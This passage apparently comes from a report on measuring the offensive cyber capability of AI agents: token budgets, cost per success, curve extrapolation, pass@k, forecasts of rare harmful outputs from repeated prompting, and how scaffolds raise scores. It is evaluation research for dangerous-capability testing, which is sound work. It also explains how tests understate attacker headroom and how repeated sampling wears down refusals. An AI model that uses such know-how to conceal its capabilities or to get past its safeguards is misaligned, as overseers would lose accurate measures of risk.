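A tester with 50 million tokens can use them all on one attempt or divide them among ten. McFadyen and colleagues compared the two approaches on their five main benchmarks, counting the ten short attempts as a success if any succeeded. Dividing the tokens raised the average success rate from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam and from 50% to 78% on HealthBench. It added about 3 percentage points on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro and 6 on TerminalBench, where a short attempt may end before the agent has made much progress. Newer models benefited less, and three of them did worse on FrontierMath when the tokens were divided.

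One long attempt doesn't always use tokens better than several shorter ones. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) examined open-ended tasks, where a solution can keep getting better. Agents improved quickly at first, then more slowly, and eventually did worse than independent attempts using the same total number of tokens. Human contestants in past competitions kept improving. A tester who tries only one way of dividing the token budget may therefore report a plateau that another division would have exceeded. McFadyen and colleagues didn't make this comparison for cyber tasks, so it is unclear which division would suit an attacker best.

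### Reach, reliability and efficiency

A higher average can mean that a model solves new tasks or that it fails less often on old ones. McFadyen and colleagues separate three quantities:

- Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two independent runs.
- Reliability is the share of runs that succeed on the tasks within its reach.
- Efficiency is the number of output tokens the model needs to solve those tasks.

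Suppose a model attempts four tasks five times each, and solves one task five times, another twice, another once and the last never. Its reach is 50%, because the task solved only once is not counted, as that success might have been luck. Its reliability is 70%, because it succeeded in seven of its ten runs on the two tasks within reach.

The difference matters because an attacker can often make up for low reliability by trying again. If an attack works in 40% of attempts and the attempts are independent, three tries give a 78% chance of at least one success. Repetition helps much less when a task is outside the model's reach. The AISI tasks that no model solved within 10 million tokens came within reach only with a larger budget.

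The researchers used the same three quantities to compare models released at different times. On the CTFs, they fitted a trend from OpenAI's o3 (April 2025) to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026). For tasks of average difficulty, reach rose by about 49 points over that year and reliability by about 22. The output tokens needed for a solution fell by about three quarters. On the 27 tasks that every model could solve, the drop was closer to 60%. This is a fairer comparison because the tasks are the same. Across all the benchmarks, reach and reliability improved more consistently than efficiency.

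None of that improvement is headroom, because it is a difference between models. But the curves also became steeper, which does affect headroom. Once a model had begun to solve CTFs, each tenfold increase in tokens almost always raised the success rate more for later models than for earlier ones. A low-budget test is therefore likely to miss more of a new model's capability than of an old one's, even if the test was adequate when it was designed. AISI reached the same conclusion from its wider set of tests, although newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks.

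*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the AI-risk research institute MIRI, has more mixed findings. The largest useful budget grows over time, but the gain per token shows no consistent trend. The choice of tasks may explain the disagreement. McFadyen and colleagues found clearly steeper curves for newer models on the CTFs, FrontierMath and TerminalBench, but little or no such trend on the other three benchmarks they checked. MIRI also estimates that a model trained with a tenth as much computing as another needs about 25 times as much computing at inference to match it, and more than that on long, hard tasks. If that holds for cyberattacks, using more tokens can only partly make up for a halt in training, and doing so takes far more computing at inference.

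### Longer tasks need more tokens

Token budgets also affect time horizons. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, estimated that the 80% time horizon on its narrow cyber tasks had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. AISI deliberately set a low limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Without that limit, the best models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate a time horizon.

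In July, AISI used a different statistical fit to estimate the effect of a larger token budget. For frontier models, the estimated 80% horizon rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. For one recent model, the same twentyfold increase raised the horizon from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. That single-model gain, more than three hours of human working time, is a measure of headroom.

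The 14-hour figure is much less certain than the 4-hour one because it depends on a fitted curve that extends past the longest task in AISI's suite, which in May took 12 hours. Only six tasks took eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt even with the small budget, so they couldn't be used to measure what more tokens would add for that model. The estimate is still good evidence that the horizon grew a lot, even though the figure itself is unreliable.

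The token budget also affects how fast models appear to be improving. For models released over the previous year, AISI's fitted trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If horizons doubled every six months at the smaller budget, they would double in a little under four months at the larger one. A government that tracks progress with a small fixed budget could therefore underestimate both how capable models are and how fast they are improving.

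AISI's explanation is that tasks that take people longer also take agents more tokens. It compared 78 of its own CTFs with 211 of METR's software tasks, and for each one took the cheapest successful run by any model. The relationship follows a power law,

T = k × h^a

where T is the number of tokens, h is the time a skilled person needs, k is a constant and a is between about 0.7 and 1. With these exponents, a task that takes a person twice as long needs 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens. AISI also gives round figures of thousands of tokens for a minute of human work, millions for an hour and billions for a week. Those imply a much steeper relationship, since under the fitted law an hour-long task should need at most 60 times as many tokens as a one-minute task. The fitted exponent is probably the better guide because it rests on 289 tasks, but the mismatch makes either a poor basis for calculating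 the cost of a week-long attack. Tasks that no model solved are also missing from the data, and they may need far more.

A small token cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. No model completed The Last Ones, which would take an expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens. The same relationship helps explain why the average success rate rises so smoothly, since each increase in budget brings slightly longer tasks within reach. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* (Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues) likewise argues that results on individual tasks explain scaling better than the average does.

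Running out of tokens can't be the only cause of failure, though. Under the power law, a token budget 20 times as large would be enough for tasks at least 20 times as long, but the estimated horizons grew only six or seven times. Other failures must have causes such as a mistake from which the agent never recovers or a skill that the model lacks.

### What a success costs

A success rate of 1% sounds harmless until one asks the price of an attempt. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead*, published in December 2025, proposes a measure called expected cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025) had introduced an equivalent measure for language models in general. If an attempt costs C on average and succeeds with probability R, then

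cost per success = C / R

On one of Irregular's challenges, involving a misused encryption scheme, a leading model succeeded in 1.7% of runs at an average of $3.81 per run, or about $224 per success. On a harder challenge that involved moving through a network, the model succeeded in about 4% of runs at $40.18 each, or $965 per success. Success rates alone can therefore mislead about which challenge is further out of reach, since the model succeeded less often on the encryption challenge but each success cost less than a quarter as much.

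The measure depends on when the tester stops each run. Suppose a tester runs a task ten times, at $1 per million tokens. Four of the runs would succeed, after 2, 4, 5 and 30 million tokens, and the other six would never succeed.

| Token cap per run | Successes | Total cost | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0 | $10 | – |
| 2 million | 1 | $20 | $20 |
| 5 million | 3 | $46 | $15 |
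| 10 million | 3 | $81 | $27 |
| 50 million | 4 | $341 | $85 |

At very small caps, nearly all the money goes on runs that stop too early. As the cap rises, more runs reach the goal and the cost per success falls. It rises again once most of the runs still going are hopeless, because each further success then costs more than the average so far. On Cybench, raising the cap for DeepSeek v4 Flash from $0.80 to $2.10 increased the cost per solved challenge from $1.03 to $1.45. By Kassianik and colleagues' accounting, each of the roughly four additional solutions cost about $4.60.

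AISI and Irregular found curves of this shape on their difficult challenges and suggest that the lowest point can help testers choose a budget. That works for estimating what an attack would cost a thrifty attacker, but it can understate headroom. In the invented example, a tester who stopped at the cheapest cap would report 30% instead of 40%. Across many tasks, some that a more patient attacker could solve would look unsolvable. A state that badly wants access to one particular system has little reason to stop at the cheapest cap.

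Irregular argues that cost matters most when attackers can try many targets, retry freely and tolerate frequent failure. It matters less for an attack on one well-guarded system, where a failed attempt may alert the defenders and close the way in. Dollar figures also go out of date. If prices fall tenfold in a year, an attack that costs $500 today will cost $50 without any change to the model. Irregular recommends also reporting token counts and how much testers spent on challenges that no run solved. A failure after $10,000 of computing is much better evidence of a real limit than a failure after $2.

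Extra spending helps with some security tasks more than others. Kassianik and colleagues also tested models on investigations that required searching a company's logs for traces of an attack. Doubling DeepSeek v4 Flash's budget from $2.10 to $4.20 raised its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%. Strong models did well with a few carefully chosen searches. This is one defensive benchmark, so it doesn't show that attackers generally gain more from extra computing than defenders do, but it is a reason not to assume that they gain equally.

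### What a single number leaves out

Reports on AI models usually give one score. METR's note describes the common ways to reduce a curve to a single figure and explains when each fails. The score at a fixed budget is enough if the curve flattens early. Otherwise it can rank models in the wrong order. Suppose model A scores 40% at 1 million tokens and 45% at 50 million, while model B scores 30% and 60%. A test with 1 million tokens ranks A first, although B has six times as much headroom over that range and scores 15 percentage points higher at 50 million.

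Some testers instead report the score at the plateau, which is undefined if the curve never flattens. Others fix a target score and report what it costs to reach. That figure is useful for tracking prices, but it can't show that a new model reaches scores the old one couldn't reach at any price. The slope of the curve shows how much the next increase in spending will raise the score, but not how capable the model already is. A time horizon compares the agent with people, but it normally depends on one fixed budget for the agent.

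METR also describes the expenditure horizon, a measure that uses the whole curve. It is the largest budget at which an agent does at least as well as a person with the same budget. Agents tend to do better than people on small budgets and worse on large ones, so the two curves often cross. The measure has no finite value if the agent outperforms people at every budget, and it becomes unstable when the curves are nearly parallel.

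Even a complete curve can hide a change near the top of the scale. A rise from 98% to 99.8% looks flat on a graph, but it means a tenth as many failures. When reliability matters, METR suggests plotting −log10(1 − p), where p is the success rate. This counts the "nines", so 90% scores 1, 99% scores 2 and 99.9% scores 3. If an attack needs 50 steps in a row to succeed, raising each step's reliability from 98% to 99.8% would raise the attack's chance of success from 36% to 90%.

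In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, Noam Brown argues that companies should use performance curves in their preparedness frameworks, which are their policies for responding to dangerous capabilities. The main obstacle is cost, since some evaluations now need hundreds of millions of tokens. AISI's *Optimal stopping* describes a tool that stops repeating a task once the estimate is precise enough or has stopped changing. In trials on public benchmarks, it cut the planned runs by 57% to 97% without affecting the scores. The tool requires more data when the estimated success rate is below 1%, because one rare success may be the most important result of a test for dangerous capabilities.

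An easier improvement would be for testers to report the token limit they used. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 published sources that describe how testers ran these seven benchmarks, and 42 of them gave no token limit. Readers of those 42 sources can't tell whether the model would have scored higher with more tokens.

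## Predicting beyond the largest budget tested

A tester who stops at 50 million tokens may still need to estimate what an attacker could do with 500 million. The obvious method is to fit a curve to the measured points and extend it. The headroom estimate then depends mostly on the tester's choice of formula for the curve, and the measured points may not be enough to determine which formula to use.

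### Three curves through two points

Suppose that a frozen model succeeds in 5% of attempts on a set of cyber tasks at 2 million tokens, and in 30% at 50 million. At least three formulas could describe its success rate S at a budget of t tokens:

- a line in log tokens, S = a + b × log10(t)
- a logistic curve, S = 1 / (1 + (m/t)^β)
- a logistic curve with a ceiling, S = c / (1 + (m/t)^β)

A logistic curve is S-shaped when tokens are on a logarithmic axis. It rises slowly at first, fastest in the middle, and then levels off at 100%, or at c if it has a ceiling. It reaches half its final height at the budget m, and β sets its steepness. If c is 32%, a tester can choose the other constants so that all three curves pass exactly through both points.

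| Tokens per attempt | Line | Logistic | Logistic with 32% ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 10 million | 17.5% | 13% | 20% |
| 25 million | 25% | 21% | 27% |
| 50 million | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 100 million | 35% | 40% | 31% |
| 500 million | 48% | 66% | 32% |

The headroom from a tenfold larger budget is therefore 18, 36 or 2 points.

The tester can get some of the missing evidence at no extra cost, because the same runs also give the success rate at 10 million tokens. With 355 independent runs, the standard error there would be about 2 points, which is small enough to tell the two logistic curves apart but not to tell the line from the curve with a ceiling. Raising the cap to 100 million tokens would help more, since the predictions there are 4 or 5 points apart, but it could nearly double the cost of the test.

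Checking whether the curve is still rising doesn't show how much it has left to gain. The curve with the 32% ceiling gains almost 3 points over the last doubling before the cap, or about 9 points per tenfold increase. That is well above the threshold of 1 that McFadyen and colleagues use for a plateau, but the curve is only 2 points below its ceiling.

### Smooth averages and abrupt tasks

The average success rate also hides what happens on each task. Imagine ten tasks that a model always solves once it has enough tokens and never solves with fewer. The first needs 1 million tokens, the next 2 million, then 4 million, and so on up to 512 million. The average rises by 10 percentage points with each doubling, which makes a straight line on a logarithmic token axis, even though the success rate on each task jumps from 0% to 100%. Now suppose the model lacks a skill that the four hardest tasks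 need. The average follows the same line up to 60% at 32 million tokens and then stops rising, and the tester could not have predicted this from the earlier part of the curve.

Jorgensen and colleagues found that each task in two agent evaluations has its own S-shaped curve. The number of tokens an agent needs to solve a given task varies little from run to run on a logarithmic scale. The researchers explain this with a random walk, a process that moves forward or back by chance at each step.

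A simple version shows why such curves are steep. Suppose each step takes an agent one unit closer to its goal with probability 60% and one unit further away with probability 40%. If the goal is 100 units away, the agent needs 500 steps on average to reach it. Raising the budget from 300 steps to 700, a little more than double, increases its chance of getting there from about 1% to about 95%.

With independent attempts, by contrast, if each has the same small chance of success, raising the chance of at least one success from 1% to 95% takes about 300 times as many attempts. A long attempt keeps its progress, whereas a new one starts from zero. In the random walk, one run of 500 steps reaches the goal a little over half the time, but two separate runs of 250 steps reach it well under 1% of the time. A tester therefore can't use a curve for many short attempts to predict the result of one long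 attempt, or the reverse.

Task curves have a regular shape, so short runs contain some information about longer ones. Jorgensen and colleagues fitted their model to 20 runs cut off at 1 million tokens each, or at most 20 million tokens in total. The full evaluation used five runs on each of 107 tasks, with a budget of 50 million tokens per run, or up to 27 billion in total. The short runs were enough to distinguish one generation of models from the next, but not to predict which new tasks a later model would solve. The researchers conclude that testers will still need larger budgets.

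The second result matters more for estimating headroom. Ranking two models is much easier than finding the budget at which one of them first completes a particular attack. If an agent has never solved a task, its failures give only a lower bound on the budget it needs. It might succeed at twice the largest budget tested, at a hundred times that budget, or never.

### Many independent attempts

An attacker can also spend a large budget on many separate attempts. The standard measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt at a task succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent,

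pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A task with a per-attempt success rate p of 1% has a pass@k of 63% after 100 attempts and 99% after 500. The chance that every attempt fails decays exponentially with the number of attempts.

The average over many tasks behaves differently. In 2024, Bradley Brown and colleagues reported in *Large Language Monkeys* that average success on sets of mathematics and coding problems followed a power law,

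−log(average pass@k) ≈ a × k^(−b)

where a and b depend on the model and the benchmark. If b is 0.3, ten times as many attempts cut the left-hand side in half, which turns the success rate into its own square root. A model that starts at 50% would go to 71%, then 84%, then 92%. This is much slower than the exponential improvement on each task.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explained the difference. Using 128 mathematics problems and 159 harmful prompts that models are trained to refuse, they confirmed that individual tasks follow the exponential formula. The average improves more slowly because the easy tasks are solved early, leaving harder and harder ones. For example, if success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the share of tasks still unsolved after k attempts is 1/(k + 1). After 99 attempts, 1% are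 unsolved, nearly all with a very low p.

Schaeffer and colleagues proved that the power law appears if, and under mild conditions only if, the density of tasks near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1). A smaller b means that more tasks are nearly impossible and gains are slower. One model in their data, Llama 3 8B, improved faster than any power law. It had complied with every harmful prompt within the allowed number of attempts, so it had no group of nearly impossible tasks.

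The average success rate of a single attempt is therefore a poor guide to the success rate after many. Suppose the average is 10%. If every task has a p of 10%, the model will solve nearly all of them within 100 attempts. If p varies across tasks according to a beta distribution (a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1) with parameters 1 and 9, it will solve 92%. With parameters 0.1 and 0.9, where most tasks are close to impossible and a few are easy, it will solve 41%.

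Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, compared ways of predicting pass@k from a small sample. They had 10,000 recorded attempts at each of 100 to 200 problems per dataset, so they could check every prediction. The most common method, which assumes a power law and fits a straight line to the logarithms of pass@k and k, did badly and sometimes predicted success rates above 100%. One reason is that the fitted points all come from the same attempts, so their errors are related. Another is that the power law may hold only at large k, in which case a small sample shows a different trend.

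Their own method instead estimates the distribution of task difficulty by fitting a beta distribution to the number of successes and failures on each task, then calculates pass@k from it. It also gives more attempts to the tasks with the fewest successes so far, because the hardest tasks determine pass@k at large k. Its predictions came closest to the true values across the models and datasets tested.

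The method has limits that matter for cyber tasks. It assumes that p stays the same from one attempt to the next, so it doesn't apply to an agent that learns from its failures. With 10,000 attempts per problem, the researchers could not check probabilities below about 1 in 10,000. The fitted distribution may also have the wrong shape. A beta distribution gives every task some chance of success, so its predictions always approach 100% as attempts increase. If some tasks are impossible for the model, the real curve levels off below 100%, and the method can't detect this.

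Small samples can't show which tasks those are. If an agent fails at a task five times out of five, its true success rate could still be as high as 45%, at the 95% confidence level. After 1,000 straight failures, it could still be as high as 0.3%, which matters if an attacker is willing to keep trying.

### Forecasts from the most extreme cases

When the concern is a single rare success, the few most successful cases matter more than the average. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability that each prompt in a sample would draw a harmful response from the model. They then used only the ten highest probabilities to predict the highest probability in a much larger set of prompts.

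The method comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics used to study rare floods and other record events. It converts each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and assumes that among the top prompts this score rises linearly with the logarithm of the number of prompts, so each tenfold increase in prompts multiplies −log p by the same factor.

Suppose the best prompt in a hundred works 0.01% of the time and the best in a thousand works 0.1% of the time. The factor is then 0.75, so the best prompt in 10,000 is forecast to work about 0.6% of the time, and the best in 100,000 about 2%. A test with 1,000 prompts and one response to each would probably have produced no successes.

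Jones and colleagues used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts. Even a forecast that is off by a factor of ten can show that a behaviour absent from a small test is likely to appear in heavy use.

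*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses estimates of this kind to answer a related question, which is how likely it is that at least one of n new prompts exceeds a danger level τ. If F(τ) is the share of prompts below that level, the answer is

1 − F(τ)^n

If 99.9% of prompts are below the level, the chance that at least one of 1,000 exceeds it is 63%.

Someone forecasting headroom could apply the same mathematics to variations of a scaffold, for example by testing 100 combinations of prompts and settings and forecasting the best result from 10,000. The forecast would hold only if the later combinations resembled the earlier ones. Jones and colleagues assumed that test prompts and later prompts come from the same source, and that attackers don't adapt to what they see. Someone who invents a new kind of scaffold breaks the first assumption, so the method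 is better suited to predicting gains from trying more variations of an existing scaffold than gains from inventing a new kind.

### What day-long runs show

Several studies from the second half of 2026 measured agents for long enough to compare possible curve shapes. The largest is *EdgeBench* (2026), from ByteDance's Seed research team, which covers 134 tasks in science, software, optimisation, office work, formal mathematics and games. Each of five models made three 12-hour attempts at every task, and could submit improved versions and receive feedback throughout.

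Progress on single tasks was irregular, with long plateaus and sudden jumps. Averaged over all 134 tasks, the best score so far very closely followed a logistic curve with a ceiling. The curve's typical error was 0.39 points, compared with 0.72 for a straight line in log time. The table of results also shows smaller gains per doubling of time later in the run. Claude Opus 4.8 gained 6.7 points between hours 2 and 4, 4.1 between hours 4 and 8, and 3.2 between hours 6 and 12.

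The ByteDance team also offers an explanation. Solving part of a task helps an agent solve neighbouring parts, so progress speeds up at first, then slows as fewer parts remain. If x is the share of the attainable score already reached,

dx / d(log t) = β × x × (1 − x)

The solution to this equation is the logistic curve. The argument requires that progress on one part of a task helps about equally with all the others, and the team notes that it can fail when a task has a strong bottleneck. An example would be a network attack in which nothing works until the agent gets past one particular machine.

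*EdgeBench* gives good evidence that gains slow down, but its evidence for the level at which they stop is weaker. Three other S-shaped formulas fitted almost as well, with errors of about 0.40 points, and their predictions may differ far outside the measured range. The team tested its forecasts by using the first 6.5 hours of the 12-hour run to predict the rest. The errors stayed below 1 point, but 12 hours is less than twice 6.5, so this is weak evidence that forecasts would hold at ten times the measured budget. The team describes the fitted ceiling as what is attainable over the measured range, not necessarily an absolute limit.

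Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Scaling*, asked whether one model's curve can predict another's. They combined part of the *EdgeBench* data with AutoLab, a set of long research and engineering tasks, which gave them ten categories of task and ten model versions. They modelled progress as

S / (1 − S) = A × (t / t0)^κ

where t0 is the time of the first measurement, A is the odds of success at that time, and each doubling of time multiplies the odds by 2^κ. Both A and κ depended on a model's scores on other benchmarks, but in different ways. Two models could therefore begin level and then separate. In formal mathematics, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had similar early scores and clearly different later ones. A tester who has a full curve for one model and a single early score for another can't simply assume that the second will follow the first.

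Zheng and colleagues fitted their curves to roughly the first two thirds of each run and predicted the rest with a typical error of 2.3 points, compared with 3.1 points for assuming no further change. Scores moved so little late in the runs that even a poor forecast would have looked accurate.

They also found that late gains came from fewer models. Between the first and last intervals measured, the average score rose from 38 to 45, while the share of models still improving on a given task fell from 83% to 48%. An average can therefore rise slowly because a few runs are still improving after many have stopped, and those few are the runs that matter in a test for dangerous capability.

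*When Agents Slow Down* tested agents at larger budgets, from 100,000 to 100 million tokens, on 14 open-ended problems. It compares solutions by Elo rating, the scale used for chess players, on which a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning. If 11 independent attempts are split into a group of ten and a group of one, the odds are also 10 to 1 that the best attempt is in the group of ten. Taking the best of several independent attempts therefore gains exactly 400 Elo points for each tenfold increase in their number, which gives a natural standard for judging agents.

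At small budgets, several of the four agents tested gained more than 400 points per tenfold increase in budget. With the problems pooled, all four were gaining less than 400 by the largest budgets. The study's suggested explanation is that an agent commits early to one approach and later struggles to abandon it.

The study used the point where the gain falls below 400 to decide how to divide a budget. For one agent on a packing puzzle, that point was 38 million tokens, which suggested splitting 100 million tokens into three sessions. Three sessions beat a single long one by 264 Elo points, or odds of about 4.6 to 1, and beat ten short ones by 355 points. *EdgeBench* had found that one continuous 12-hour run did better than six separate two-hour runs, averaging 43 against 36. The two results are compatible because *EdgeBench* did not test any number of runs between one and six. *Scaling Reasoning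 Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026) likewise found, in competitive programming, that repeated revision used tokens better than separate attempts, and that combining the two raised scores beyond the point where revision alone had levelled off.

None of these three studies of long runs measured cyberattack. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* did, on cyber ranges, and found the straight-line gains mentioned earlier. Those gains are consistent with an S-shaped curve, because a logistic curve stays within 2 points of a straight line between 20% and 80%. A tester who has measured only the middle of the curve could easily mistake one for the other. For the example at the start of this section, the long runs give reason to doubt a straight-line prediction over a wide range of budgets, but they don't show whether the ceiling is at 32% or 100%.

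Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* suggests how to find the point where larger budgets start to bring diminishing returns. As long as an agent needs about twice as many tokens for a task twice as long, it is working much as a person does, and the extra tokens go towards doing more work. Beyond some task length, which is greater for more capable models, each further increase in length takes disproportionately more compute. The essay's guess is that where results are easy to check, an agent might then need eight times the compute to double its time horizon. At that rate, a tenfold budget would only about double the horizon. The essay's curves use invented data, but a tester could look for the change by comparing an agent's cost with a person's on tasks of increasing length.

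### False plateaus

A curve can also flatten because the scaffold prevents the agent from using more tokens. Suppose that the record of a run grows by 2,000 tokens at each step and that the model can read 200,000 tokens at once. The record fills that space after 100 steps. Since the agent rereads the whole record at each step, it has used about 10 million tokens by then. If the scaffold has no way to shorten the record, the run ends there, and a tester who raises the cap from 10 million tokens to 50 million will get the same score.

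A limit on steps or time has the same effect. Poor memory is harder to notice because the run continues. An agent that forgets which passwords it has tried will keep using tokens without making progress. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), a joint testing exercise, one model regularly hit its token limit on Cybench, yet a much larger budget barely improved its success rate. The report says the model may have been spending its tokens unproductively. That could be a weakness of the model itself, or a problem that better notes would have fixed.

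A larger context window can improve an agent's score even when the agent has other ways to remember. *EdgeBench* ran Opus 4.8 on 42 tasks with context windows of 200,000 and 1 million tokens, and the agent could keep files and notes in both setups. With the larger window, it scored 5.8 points higher after two hours and 4.4 points higher after twelve. Tests using only the smaller window would have produced a curve that levelled off at a lower score.

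Real plateaus can also have opposite causes. On the cyber range The Last Ones, McFadyen and colleagues found that the oldest and newest of five models had both stopped improving. The oldest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, seemed to have reached the limit of its ability. The newest, Mythos Preview, had already completed most of the attack, so it had little left to gain there.

Testers can check for false plateaus by recording why each run ended. If most failures end at a step limit or a timeout, the plateau reflects that limit. They can then relax one limit at a time on the unsolved tasks to see whether any get solved. Older results need the same check. METR found in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) that all the models did better with larger budgets, but most levelled off far below their token caps. Those curves can't show whether the models or their scaffolds caused the levelling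 off.

### One scaffold's ceiling is not another's

Even a real plateau applies only to one combination of model and scaffold. Li and Shi (2026) showed this in *Interaction Scaling* by testing a frozen copy of Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, on 15 hard programming tasks, with the same token budget in each of several set-ups. The model's success rate levelled off when it only reasoned for longer. The rate also levelled off, at 87%, when the model wrote many separate programs and a perfect checker chose the best. It reached 100% in all three repetitions when the scaffold ran each program, showed the model which tests had failed and let it revise.

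A curve fitted to the separate attempts would have put the ceiling near 87%, yet the same model would have passed it with feedback and no extra tokens. Li and Shi argue that more reasoning and more samples can only rearrange what the model already knows, while a failed test gives it new information. This explains why feedback helps in practice, but 87% isn't a strict limit for sampling, because the pass@k formula implies that any program the model has some chance of writing will eventually appear.

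The experiment had only 15 tasks, so the gap between 87% and 100% is two tasks. The feedback came from the same tests that decided the score. Programmers usually get less help than that, but attackers often get similar feedback.

By the earlier definition, the best score reachable with a given budget is the highest that any scaffold could get with it, including scaffolds nobody has built yet. If the model in the first example does level off at 32%, that limit applies only to people using the tester's scaffold.

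## How much better scaffolds add to the same model

A plateau applies only to the scaffold being used, so engineers may be able to raise a model's score without changing the model, even after extra tokens have stopped helping. To measure how much a better scaffold adds, researchers test the same model on the same tasks with different scaffolds. Their results range from no detectable gain to almost 50 percentage points, partly because their starting scaffolds varied widely in quality.

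### METR's early estimate

In its 2024 study of GPT-4, METR also measured the gain from OpenAI's post-training, which turns a raw text predictor into a usable assistant. In METR's simplest scaffold, the raw model solved 5% of the 195 tasks and the post-trained June 2023 version solved 30%. This 25-point gain isn't strictly headroom, because post-training changes the model's weights, but it is useful for comparison. It was about three times the eight points that METR's scaffold work added, and about as large as the gain from replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's best scaffold.

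METR gave reasons why its figures might be wrong in either direction. It chose tasks of a difficulty at which these agents were likely to differ, and left out some groups of tasks on which a GPT-4 Turbo agent never succeeded. Both choices make differences between agents look larger. METR also spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model, so the 5% was probably too low. But dangerous tasks may be less like the work OpenAI had already trained GPT-4 to do, which would leave more easy gains.

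Two open-source scaffolds did noticeably worse than METR's simplest one with the same model. If METR had used either as its baseline, its work would have appeared to add more than eight points.

### Simple loops and structured scaffolds

The most basic scaffold in common use is ReAct, a loop in which the model acts, reads the result and acts again. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared it with two more structured designs. One divides the work between a planner, an actor and a rater that reviews progress. The other makes the model write a full plan before it can use any tools. Five models attempted 139 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants that requires web searches, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Starace planned three attempts per question in each scaffold.

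The table shows the gap in percentage points between each model's best and worst scaffold. A fault in Anthropic's interface cut short many attempts by the Claude models, so the last two columns treat those attempts in different ways.

| Model | Easier questions, broken attempts left out | Harder questions, broken attempts left out | Harder questions, broken attempts counted as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
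| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 | 14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

The largest gap was 28 points, from 56% with ReAct to 84% with the planner, actor and rater. Starace predicted before the experiment that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. That was true of the Claude models on the easier questions, but on the harder ones the strongest, Opus, had the largest gap.

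The scaffold's structure can't explain all of the 28-point gap, because the tools also differed. ReAct had a web browser, while the other two scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor. Opus gained almost equally from both structured scaffolds, so nearly all of its gap is between ReAct and the two scaffolds with different tools. Gemini's results allow a cleaner comparison because the tools were identical. It answered 86% of the harder questions when it planned first and 75% with the planner, actor and rater.

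Starace also switched off every model's reasoning mode. That may have exaggerated the benefit of structure, since a reasoning model might have planned without being made to. Only 5,907 of the 6,255 scheduled attempts finished, leaving half of the 30 combinations of model, scaffold and difficulty incomplete. The gap between the best and worst scaffolds can never be negative, so noise inflates it. Three equally good scaffolds, each with a standard error of 3 points, would show an average gap of about 5 points. GPT-5.5's gaps could therefore be mostly chance.

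Splitting the work among several agents can also lower a score. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team, using the same tools, prompts and total compute. On financial analysis, a team with a coordinator raised average success from a single agent's 35% to 63%. On a planning game, all four kinds of team did worse than a single agent, and a team whose members worked separately cut average success from 57% to 17%. Agents can look through a company's filings and news at the same time, but each step in the planning game depended on the one before.

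*Towards a science of scaling agent systems* (Kim and Liu, 2026), a Google study, covered 180 combinations of model, team and benchmark in its first version. A formula using measurable features of the task explained about half of the variation in results. The current version has 260 combinations, and the formula explains only 37%, although it still picks the best arrangement in 87% of cases outside the data used to fit it. The two added benchmarks involve fixing software bugs and doing jobs on the command line, which are closer to cyberattack than the tasks in the original four. On bug fixing, teams did 2% to 15% worse than a single agent in relative terms. On command-line jobs, they ranged from 19% worse to 2% better. The study used only 20 tasks per combination on these two benchmarks, so the figures are rough.

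A scaffold that makes a model perform worse doesn't reduce the model's headroom, because an attacker can use a single agent instead. But a tester who tries only an elaborate scaffold may mistake the resulting score for the model's limit. Because the budgets were equal, the results also don't show what a team could do if an attacker paid for every member to work at full length.

### Well-built scaffolds often score about the same

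*Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (METR, 2026) found no sign that companies' coding agents get much more out of a model than a tester's own scaffold does, despite the great deal of engineering put into them. METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's Claude Code and in ReAct, then repeatedly resampled the results to estimate the uncertainty. Claude Code had the longer time horizon in 50.7% of the samples, about what a coin toss would give. For GPT-5, OpenAI's Codex beat Triframe, a METR scaffold that generates and rates several possible actions at each step, in only 14.5% of samples. Giving Opus four times as many tokens in Claude Code barely changed its time horizon.

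METR suggests that the products are built for a person who checks in on the work, whereas in its tests the agent works without a user. GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs by offering further help, though no user was there to reply. METR also thought that small changes, such as a prompt telling the agent not to give up early, might moderately improve the products' scores. Its comparison is therefore good evidence against a large hidden gain from the products as sold, but weaker evidence about what someone could achieve by adapting them.

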